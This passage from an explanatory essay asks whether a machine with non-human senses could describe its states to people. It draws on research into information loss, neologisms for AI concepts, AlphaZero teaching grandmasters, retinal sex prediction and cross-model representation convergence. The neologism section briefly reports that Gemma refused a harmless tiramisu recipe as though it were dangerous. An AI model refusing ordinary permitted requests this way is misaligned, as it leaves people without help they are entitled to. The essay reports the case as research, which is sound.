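For one pixel of a thermal camera with 1,000 equally likely levels, the formula gives a richness of log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If the machine reports "hot" for the upper 500 levels and "cool" for the rest, the word conveys one bit and leaves about 8.97 bits unexpressed. Reporting the exact level, such as "level 612", leaves none. On this definition, a state is more or less ineffable only relative to a given message, and a longer or better-chosen message can reduce the loss.

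Ji and colleagues also suggest why people lose so much when they describe their experiences. They start from theories on which people are conscious of what is in working memory, the small store that keeps information available for a few seconds. They argue that working memory relies on attractors, which are patterns of neural activity that nearby patterns tend to turn into. Many slightly different patterns settle into the same attractor, just as a ball released anywhere on a valley's slopes ends up at the bottom. This erases the differences between the patterns, but the attractor is easy to label with a word because the system always ends up in one attractor or another.

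An erased difference may be unimportant. Ji and colleagues describe recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, in which small groups of neurons each had one to three distinct modes of response and jumped abruptly between them. A simple classifier identified the sound the mouse had heard with 86.2% accuracy when given only each group's mode, and with 87.3% accuracy when given the full activity. Reducing the activity to a few categories discarded much detail but kept nearly all the information the classifier needed to identify the sound.

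It is unclear whether attractors explain anything about a machine that watches motors, because the evidence for them comes mostly from brains and from one type of artificial network with feedback loops. But the formula for lost information applies to any system that turns a state into a message, with or without attractors. It also applies to each stage separately, including the step from the words to the listener's understanding of them. Ji and colleagues argue that more is lost at that step when the two minds are less alike. By that argument, the engineer might learn much less from a sentence than another machine of the same kind would.

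They hope to explain the richness and ineffability of experience in purely physical terms, but allow that their model may leave some questions about consciousness open. Nagel's question of what an experience is like is probably one of these. A machine whose only sensor registers whether a magnetic field is present could report the sensor's state in one word and lose nothing, but somebody could still ask what the presence of the field was like for the machine. On the other hand, a woman describing a crowded street to a friend over the telephone leaves out nearly all the detail, although her friend knows what it is like to see a street.

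### A thermal image read aloud

Speech is a slow way to transmit a picture. A small thermal image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 1,000 possible levels, holds at most 10,000 × 9.97 bits, or about 100,000 bits. It holds that much only if every level is equally likely and the pixels are independent of one another.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast people convey information in speech. They recorded 170 adults, native speakers of 17 languages, reading aloud 15 short texts with the same meaning in every language, and counted syllables per second. They used separate collections of written text to calculate how hard each language's syllables are to predict from the syllable before. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains the results as a guessing game, in which five bits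 per syllable means choosing among 32 possible syllables and eight bits means choosing among 256.

Multiplying speech rate by information per syllable gave an average of 39.15 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. Individual speakers ranged from 4.3 to 9.1 syllables a second, but information rates varied less because people speak more slowly in languages that carry more information per syllable. Switching from English to Vietnamese would therefore do little to increase the rate at which the machine could convey information.

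At 39 bits a second, 100,000 bits take about 43 minutes. Thirty such images, one second of ordinary video, would take over 21 hours. The 43-minute figure assumes an efficient code. The bits that Coupé and colleagues counted measure how unpredictable the syllables are, not their meaning, so ordinary sentences about temperature would not convey pixel values at that rate. If the machine read out three digits for each pixel in English, it would need about 36,000 syllables, which would take an hour and a half without a pause at the study's average speed of 6.63 syllables a second.

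Most of those bits are redundant, because neighbouring pixels on a metal casing usually have nearly the same temperature. If each pixel could be predicted from its neighbours to within eight equally likely levels, it would need three bits instead of ten, which would cut the 43 minutes to 13. Some of the remaining variation is sensor noise, which the machine can leave out without losing any information about the motor.

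The message can be much shorter still if it includes only what the engineer needs. If the engineer wants to know which of 16 parts is unusually warm, and by how many degrees from a range of 32 possible values, the answer contains 4 + 5 = 9 bits. "The left bearing is nine degrees warmer than the right" takes about two seconds to say. The other 99,991 bits are lost, in Ji and colleagues' sense, but the engineer has no use for them.

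Such short answers are possible because she already knows what matters. If she asks only about bearings, the machine may never mention an odd pattern of heat across the casing that comes before an unfamiliar kind of failure. She can ask more questions, and 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, but she has to know which ones to ask. She should therefore worry about losing the distinctions that neither she nor the machine has recognized as relevant, and the size of the image gives little indication of how many there are.

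People seem to have a similar problem describing what they see. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, cite an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits a second. Someone reading silently takes in about 190 bits a second, counting eight bits per character, so the optic nerve carries about 50,000 times as much information as the text provides. The real ratio is probably larger, because readers can predict many letters from the ones before. Fernando and colleagues conclude that words and other symbols cannot fully reproduce an experience, and that people find consciousness so puzzling partly because they long to be understood completely but cannot be.

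Fernando and colleagues claim that even a language's whole vocabulary could not hold all the information in the feel of an English breakfast. That is true of any single word but doubtful for language as a whole, since speakers can combine words without limit. Ji and colleagues point out that a picture worth a thousand words can still be described, because one can say a thousand words. The limit is the listener's time and memory. A screen avoids much of this limit, since an engineer can take in a false-colour image of the motor at a glance, but she then learns from the image rather than from the machine's description.

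### What language conveys about a missing sense

If words can convey the structure of a sense to those who lack it, people blind from birth should know a good deal about seeing. LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, a study from the psychologist Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University. Sighted adults and adults blind from birth read or heard short scenarios and judged how likely someone would be to see or hear something. The scenarios varied the distance (next to the observer, across the street or a block away), the time available (a glance or a stare) and features of the object such as size. The two groups gave highly consistent answers.

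The result supports Nagel's idea of an objective phenomenology, within the limit he expected it to have. Blind participants knew how visibility depends on size, distance and time, which are structural facts about sight. Their answers do not show that they knew what seeing is like, and Nagel would not have expected them to know. The result doesn't bear on Evans's argument, because the scenarios used broad categories and did not ask anyone to distinguish neighbouring shades. The blind participants also did not have to rely on language alone. Sounds are harder to make out at a distance and easier with more time to listen, so they could have reasoned from hearing.

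GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given the same test, which helps to separate these explanations because neither model could hear. Both models' judgements correlated highly with people's, and GPT-4's showed humanlike effects of size, distance and duration, although both models underestimated how well people perceive. LNU and colleagues infer that language contains detailed quantitative information about what people can perceive. They treat both models as trained on text alone, but OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well, so GPT-3.5 gives clearer evidence for their inference.

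A larger comparison, by Qihui Xu of Ohio State University and colleagues, found more of a gap between people's ratings of about 4,500 words and those of language models. DW's *AI art can't match human creativity, yet* (2025) reports on the study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2025. The ratings included how emotionally arousing a word's meaning is, how easily one can picture it, and how far people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a part of the body. For "flower", one rating concerned smell and another concerned movements of the torso. The models matched people well on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor ratings. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual ratings.

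The two studies are compatible. Writers often state or imply that large, near things are easier to see, and a model can apply that rule to new cases. No such rule determines how strongly people associate each of thousands of words with smell or with the torso, and writers seldom mention these associations. Xu's result therefore bears mainly on the argument from lost information. Text had left out some of what people know through their senses, and pictures restored part of it. The improvement appeared in ordinary numerical ratings, which is hard to explain if the missing part was beyond any outside description.

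Xu went further in her comments to DW, saying that a model cannot truly represent what a flower is in all its richness without smelling a rose or touching a daisy. The ratings do not establish this. They show only that the models lacked some information about people's associations, which a model could acquire without smelling anything. Even perfect agreement would not answer Nagel's question, and ratings of whole words do not measure the fine shades Evans discussed.

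Both experiments also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and both studied the reverse of the engineer's problem. In those experiments, a model had to learn about a human sense from what people had written about it over centuries. The engineer would be learning about a sense that no human author has ever had, from a machine that has no such literature to draw on. However, she can watch the motor and the machine's sensor readings while it talks. If people benefit from pictures as the models did, she would learn more from a few minutes with a thermal display than from a much longer description.

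## The view that people would need new words and training

An engineer who watches a thermal display long enough may begin to recognize a pattern that has no name. If she and the machine agree on a word for it, they no longer have to describe it every time. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need many such neologisms, or new words, to understand AI systems. It is a position paper with a few small experiments. Other studies have tested parts of the idea on language models, chess grandmasters and eye doctors.

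### Why existing words might fall short

The premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect that even the concepts they seem to share would differ on close inspection. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that surprised expert Go players in 2016 with the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern on the board that no human player had thought of.

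They assume this premise without arguing for it at length. Minsky's argument and the theorem about natural latents give some reason to expect more overlap, at least for simple quantities that many instruments can detect. But neither covers complicated patterns that only one observer has learned to pick out, and new words would be most useful for those patterns.

One reason to coin words is that successful words have a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around a particular table, because people would almost never use it, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys little. Explanations of AI systems also tend to be too detailed or too vague. A complete record of a network's calculations is exact but nobody can follow it, and tests of the network's behaviour show what it does but not how. For the motor, a list of every event from the event camera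 would be too detailed and "something is wrong" would be too vague, but a name for one recurring kind of tremor might be about right.

Words also combine with other words, so English speakers who know "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse". If the engineer calls the tremor a "brell", she can immediately ask whether the brell is getting stronger, whether the next motor has one, or what happens to it when the load drops, because the rest of each question is ordinary English.

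A new word may also make people less likely to see human concepts in machines. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label suggests that the unit stands for what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label that marks this "sentiment" as the machine's, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. Similarly, if the engineer calls a brell "wear", she may stop looking for worn bearings that have no brell.

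However, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without knowing what it means. The engineer is in this position when the machine tells her about "that kind of tremor", so she would need training as well as the word.

### Bigger models and longer descriptions

Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself. Language models have progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and computer code, so their concepts might keep approaching ours as the models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but machines that surpass people will probably widen it. They also expect adversarial examples to persist. In these, a small change to the input that seems meaningless to a person, such as one odd word in a prompt, drastically alters the output.

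Superhuman skill is only weak evidence of superhuman concepts, so the reply's inference from one to the other is rather quick. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that a machine can outperform people because it has concepts they lack, but also because it has more computing power.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but they think it would often be too cumbersome to use. Because speech carries information slowly, describing a brell might take a minute. If the engineer and the machine referred to it 40 times in a shift and had no word for it, they would spend 40 minutes on descriptions. On this point, the disagreement with people who think existing language is enough is mostly about how much time and effort the descriptions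 would take.

New words help most with patterns that are tedious to describe but regular enough to learn from examples. If a pattern follows no simple rule, a new word would not help, because someone who had learned it from a few hundred examples could not tell whether it applied to the next case.

A third alternative is to map every part of a network and its function. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this would work for very large models. They add that neuroscientists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map was not enough to understand the worm.

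### Teaching a language model a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests a way of adding a word to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called its embedding.

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its existing numbers can change.
2. Add one new word. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
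3. Collect questions that end with a request containing the new word, in the form "Give me a ___ answer". Pair each with an answer that shows the intended concept and one that does not.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second.
5. Ask the model what the new word means.

In symbols, step 4 looks for the embedding E that minimizes

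average of L(question with the new word, chosen answer, rejected answer)

where the loss L is small when the model favours the chosen answer. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They used 2,100 training examples for each word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers.

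The more surprising finding came from step 5, where Gemma could often describe the new words without having seen definitions of them. It described the word for wrong answers as referring to answers that lack completeness and coherence and are "like a digital shrug". In this method the model describes its own new word, whereas a verbalizer is trained to describe another network's activations.

A description like this could be a confabulation, so Hewitt and colleagues devised a test called plug-in evaluation. They put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. For the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into instructions. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. Single synonyms closed much less, averaging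 25% for the first one Gemma offered and 39% for the best one.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than the names of three ingredients and the word "Repeat". Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes the models' answers shorter, but people do not use it to ask for brevity. Both models come from Google, so unrelated systems might not respond to "lack" in the same way.

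"Lack" partly passes the plug-in test, yet a person who read it in its ordinary sense would learn almost nothing about the trained word. The test measures whether a description has the right effect on a machine, but an engineer also needs to understand the description. The longer descriptions usually did better on both counts. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", however, the long description closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma's replies contained many uses of "like" and that Gemini copied the habit instead of describing it.

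Another source of error may be that word's initial embedding, which was copied from the one for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none closed more than 5% of the gap. They probably reflected the word's starting point and missed what training had added.

These seven concepts already had English names, and the researchers were teaching them to the machine. Another experiment came closer to an alien concept. It used a trained word for a quality that English has no word for, that of answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt.

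The position paper includes an attempt to learn from the machine. Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and worst answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". In the "extremely not" case, Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe as though the recipe were dangerous, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. People could thus learn something about the machine's standards by using the word in different sentences. But none of these experiments tested whether a person could learn a machine's concept well enough to apply it.

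### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues carried out such a test with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They looked inside it for ideas that strong players did not already have.

They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, which they represented as a list of numbers v. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared a continuation that it preferred with a worse one, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

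v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the activation after t moves of the worse one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. "Simplest" means that the absolute values of the numbers in v have the smallest possible sum, so most of the numbers are zero. The inequality is reversed for ideas that AlphaZero avoids.

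The longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports checks on concepts that people already know. For a set of standard strategic themes, vectors found with a version of the method gave the right ordering for about 90% of new positions. Pushing AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a theme could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme. Unlike a probe, this second check tests whether the network uses the information.

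The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught, using an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as the student. They picked a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

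The researchers then applied a second filter, for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the activations that grandmasters' games produce in AlphaZero, and then from those that its own games produce. They kept a concept only if the second reconstruction was consistently better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because players may know ideas they seldom get to use in recorded games.

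Four grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or gave them a description of it.

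| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one successful case, a player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In one of the practice puzzles, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness is a known technique, but the grandmaster had not seen it used this way.

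Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because four people are a very small sample. Some puzzles may have been harder than others. The practice may also have prompted players to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think top grandmasters already do this. All four grandmasters studied the concept puzzles, so there was no comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers made that comparison with their student networks, and making it with people would have helped to show what the grandmasters had learned.

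In one failure, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because it let the opponent keep extra material, while AlphaZero gave more weight to space. Schut and colleagues also report in their 2023 preprint that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another, apparently because they noticed the idea but didn't trust it. People also have limited time and energy and often prefer a safe, simple win, whereas AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to finish quickly.

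The experiment supports the case for training more than the case for new words, because the grandmasters learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues remark that any description in existing language will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need its own term. They struggled to describe what their puzzles had in common, but they did not test whether a name would have helped the grandmasters. The grandmasters also saw everything that AlphaZero saw, since both players in chess can see the whole board.

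### What networks find in photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues published a neural network that could tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. Its area under the curve was 97%, which is the probability that it ranks a random pair of eyes, one male and one female, in the right order. Guessing would give 50%. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that the result had interested ophthalmologists but that nobody had yet replicated it.

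*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a later network from another group that came close to this result, reaching 93% after training on 84,743 photographs. On 252 photographs from a different source, it identified the sex correctly 78.6% of the time. Clinicians did not know of any distinct differences between male and female retinas.

Some of the difference was easy to name. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that combining familiar measurements, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, reached 77.9% in young adults. Women's discs were more oval, for instance. The studies used different patients, so the shortfall from 93% or 97% only roughly indicates how much these measurements miss.

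In the 2023 study *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to teach doctors what a network had found. They trained the network on 4,746 photographs and used standard tools to visualize what affected its decisions. Some of these tools highlight the important regions of an image but do not show what matters within them. The researchers therefore used these visualizations only as a source of ideas, listing 14 specific differences that might exist between male and female eyes.

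They measured all 14 in a new set of 100 photographs and found significant differences in nine. They then tested those nine in another 400 photographs, and five of the differences appeared again. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, the vessels covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The researchers then gave 26 ophthalmologists a brief training session on these features. Before the session, the ophthalmologists had scored no better than chance and no better than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards their scores rose, with an effect size of 2.63. An effect size compares the gain with how much scores vary, and a value above 0.8 usually counts as large. The effect size does not by itself show how accurate the ophthalmologists became or whether their accuracy came close to the network's.

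In this case doctors learned to see something that had been visible throughout their careers. Ordinary words such as "longer", "darker" and "more branches" were enough to direct their attention. This counts against the idea that a machine's discoveries will usually need a new vocabulary, although the researchers had looked for differences that they could state and measure.

The doctors may not have learned the network's concept, however. Delavari and colleagues confirmed in new photographs that the five differences exist in people's eyes, but this does not show that the network relied on them. That remains a plausible guess. The list may also be incomplete. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later study, found that networks could tell sex from the retinas of people with diabetic eye disease, which suggests that those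 eyes may have further sex differences that healthy ones lack.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Training would have been much harder if the pattern had been too faint to see. For example, a picture might have 10,000 pixels whose brightness varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of one unit. In pictures of faulty motors, half of the pixels, scattered over the image, might be 0.05 units brighter than usual and the other half 0.05 units darker. The random variation in each pixel would be 20 times as large as the signal, and a viewer would see no difference.

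A program that knew the pattern could add up the pixels that should be brighter and subtract the rest. The signal would total 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 units, while the random variation would be only √10,000 = 100. The two kinds of picture would differ by five standard deviations, so the program could sort more than 99% of them correctly.

Adversarial examples give some reason to suspect that real networks rely on patterns of this kind. The engineer could still use the pattern if the program displayed the total as a number. She could call it "brell", learn that values near 500 mean trouble, and check this against motors that later fail. She would know what the word refers to and what follows from it, much as she does with a thermometer reading. But no amount of practice with the pictures would let her see the pattern for herself, so she would always depend on the program.

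### What makes a machine's concept learnable

Hewitt and colleagues borrow a condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that a new concept must lie within the range of what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. This is why Schut and colleagues chose some of the best chess players in the world, whose existing knowledge was most likely to be close to AlphaZero's.

General expertise is an imperfect guide to that distance, though. The ophthalmologists started no better than people without their training but learned quickly once somebody told them where to look. The grandmasters' gains did not correspond to their playing strength. A student network also cannot fully stand in for a person. Schut and colleagues warn in their preprint that a concept that is easy to teach to another AI system may be hard for people, and a network has no habits such as protecting the king first.

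Learners also need a way to check whether they are right. Hospital records gave each patient's sex independently of the network, so doctors could learn the truth even where the network was wrong. In the chess study, AlphaZero supplied the correct answers. That is reasonable given how well it plays, but it means the grandmasters were learning to agree with it. An engineer who learned "brell" only from the machine's own labels would likewise be learning to agree with the machine.

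A fair test of the whole view would combine the methods. Researchers could show one group of engineers recordings with and without a brell, on a display that makes the difference visible, while a comparison group studied other recordings from the same motors. Half of each group could also learn a name for what they saw. If the trained engineers then classified new recordings the same way the machine did, they would have learned its concept. Comparing those who learned the name with those who didn't would show whether the word had helped. The test wouldn't show whether a brell has anything to do with wear, but the engineers could find that out by opening the bearings.

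## Whether systems with different inputs form matching representations

Optimists about translation expect observers with different senses to form similar concepts because they live in the same world. Researchers can check part of this idea by training one neural network only on images and another only on text, then comparing the activations that the same scene produces in each. Since 2024 they have argued about how to make that comparison and how much agreement it reveals.

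### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained in different ways on different data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, a photograph and a caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a network that learned enough from either would recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues expected this because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions, as Minsky expected minds in general to do.

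They also proved that convergence happens in an idealized world. Events occur one after another, every sensor gives each kind of event its own distinct reading, and a network learns by judging whether two readings came from about the same time. Training then leads to representations f for which

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

The left side is the similarity of the two representations, and the ratio on the right is how much more often a and b occur together than by chance. If a hot bearing and a tremor each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 5. It stays 5 whether the events are recorded as temperatures, event-camera data or English words, so networks trained on any of these would learn the same similarities. Colour gives the idea some support. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that networks trained only on text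 arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and got a similar arrangement by counting which colours occur together in images.

The proof works only if a sensor gives different readings for different events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out this assumption and adds a philosophical objection that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. Real sensors break the assumption. A thermal camera, for example, can give the same reading for a painted casing and a hotter bare shaft. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how closely their representations can match. Similarly, the natural latents theorem guarantees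 nothing about what only one observer can detect.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks may represent the same item with lists of numbers of different lengths, and the tenth number in one list has no particular connection with the tenth in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each network treats as similar. They gave images from Wikipedia to a vision model (a network trained on pictures) and the images' captions to a language model, then found each item's nearest neighbours in both models.

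Suppose that the two nearest neighbours of "dog" are wolf and cat in the language model, and wolf and fox in the vision model. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so the overlap for "dog" is one half. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

where k is the number of neighbours counted. A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both networks.

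With 1,024 image–text pairs and ten nearest neighbours per item (k = 10), scores rose with the ability of the language model but reached only 0.16. At that score, the networks shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of them (10/1,023), so the highest agreement was about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether this agreement is strong or weak.

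The average also hides large differences between items. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) selected the images on which four vision models' representations agreed most. Vision and language models' representations matched up to twice as well on those images as on images where the vision models disagreed. Researchers do not yet know what the high-agreement images have in common.

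The size of the neighbourhood matters to an engineer who wants a translation. If a thermal network and a language model both group hot bearings together, she can match that group to the words "hot bearing". To translate "that kind of tremor", the two networks would also have to represent the same few recordings within a large group as most alike.

### Larger collections and finer distinctions

A collection of 1,024 images may be too small to test whether two networks agree in fine detail. If it contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks, because nothing else is close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a larger collection the networks can choose different but reasonable matches. The vision network's nearest match for a car may be another car in the same pose, while the language network's is a caption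 about the same model of car in any pose.

Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for images and text stayed stable when k grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of items. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, so networks that agree at that level agree on broad categories. That would be enough for "there is a hot object" but probably not for telling two similar tremors apart.

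Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the collapse comes at least partly from the size of the test set. With more items, an item's tenth-nearest neighbour is closer to it, so matching neighbours at the same k requires finer distinctions. With k fixed at 10, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images. They also calculated the slope of this decline on logarithmic scales for different kinds of model pair. The last column below converts each slope into the share of the score that would remain after this 64-fold growth.

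| Pair of networks | Slope | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one language model with different random starts | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 2% |

The reply corrects the careless reading that the collapse showed the networks did not agree after all. The larger set is a harder test. Koepke and colleagues also describe it as a finer one, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The table supports the claim that images and text are organized differently in detail, because all the pairs took the same harder test and the mixed pairs lost far more agreement than the others.

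Short captions might explain the loss, since a caption that doesn't mention a car's pose gives the language model no way to group cars by pose. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words, written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of images by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. Vision and language models agreed 51–58% as well as vision models agreed with one another, rising to 77–85% for pairs within a single category. The higher figure counts against the group's claim that the gap is widest for the finest distinctions, and suggests that the models still agree on fine distinctions, though less than on coarse ones.

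### Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances

Two networks can both represent one bearing as more like a second than a third but differ in how much more. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found this pattern after correcting for two sources of chance agreement. First, some similarity measures give higher scores to networks with longer lists of activations, even when the networks are unrelated. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers that could match by chance.

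To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recalculated the best match many times, and found a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 looks substantial, but with a threshold of 0.40 it shrinks to 0.17.

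They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, called CKA, compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to distances between close items showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

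If this result is right, a translator has better grounds for saying "this bearing is more like that one than the other" than for saying "this bearing is twice as unusual as that one". The result concerns distances inside the networks, so it gives no reason to doubt a temperature stated in degrees.

The conclusion that only local structure is shared soon met objections. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which link all the items in a network's representation with the smallest possible total length of connections. The researchers found that the trees in vision and language models share links and that larger models generally share more, but that agreement weakens when the linked items must also be the same distance apart. They take these results as evidence of shared structure across the whole collection.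 Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always joins each item to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so comparing trees mostly repeats the result of the simpler nearest-neighbour measure.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction. The threshold τ tends to follow the layer with the highest chance score, and in some model families that score grows with model size at least as fast as the real one. For three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four model families they studied. They conclude that wider convergence is still an open question.

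Trends with size are generally fragile. In another model family, BLOOMZ, the correlation between size and neighbour overlap at the middle layers changed from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues scaled the activations differently before measuring overlap. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original 1,024-pair test with 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that agreement with vision models levels off among the language models that do best on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Agreement still rose somewhat with performance on tests closer to predicting the next word. A levelling-off would fit the expectation that human and machine concepts overlap only partly, but these studies all compared vision and language models with each other, not with people.

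Training may matter as much as size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun trained a small text encoder on the text accompanying 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 for agreement with vision models, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger. The encoder's training method, which differed from ordinary next-word prediction, and its use of text published with images could each have contributed to the result.

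### Whether a low score rules out translation
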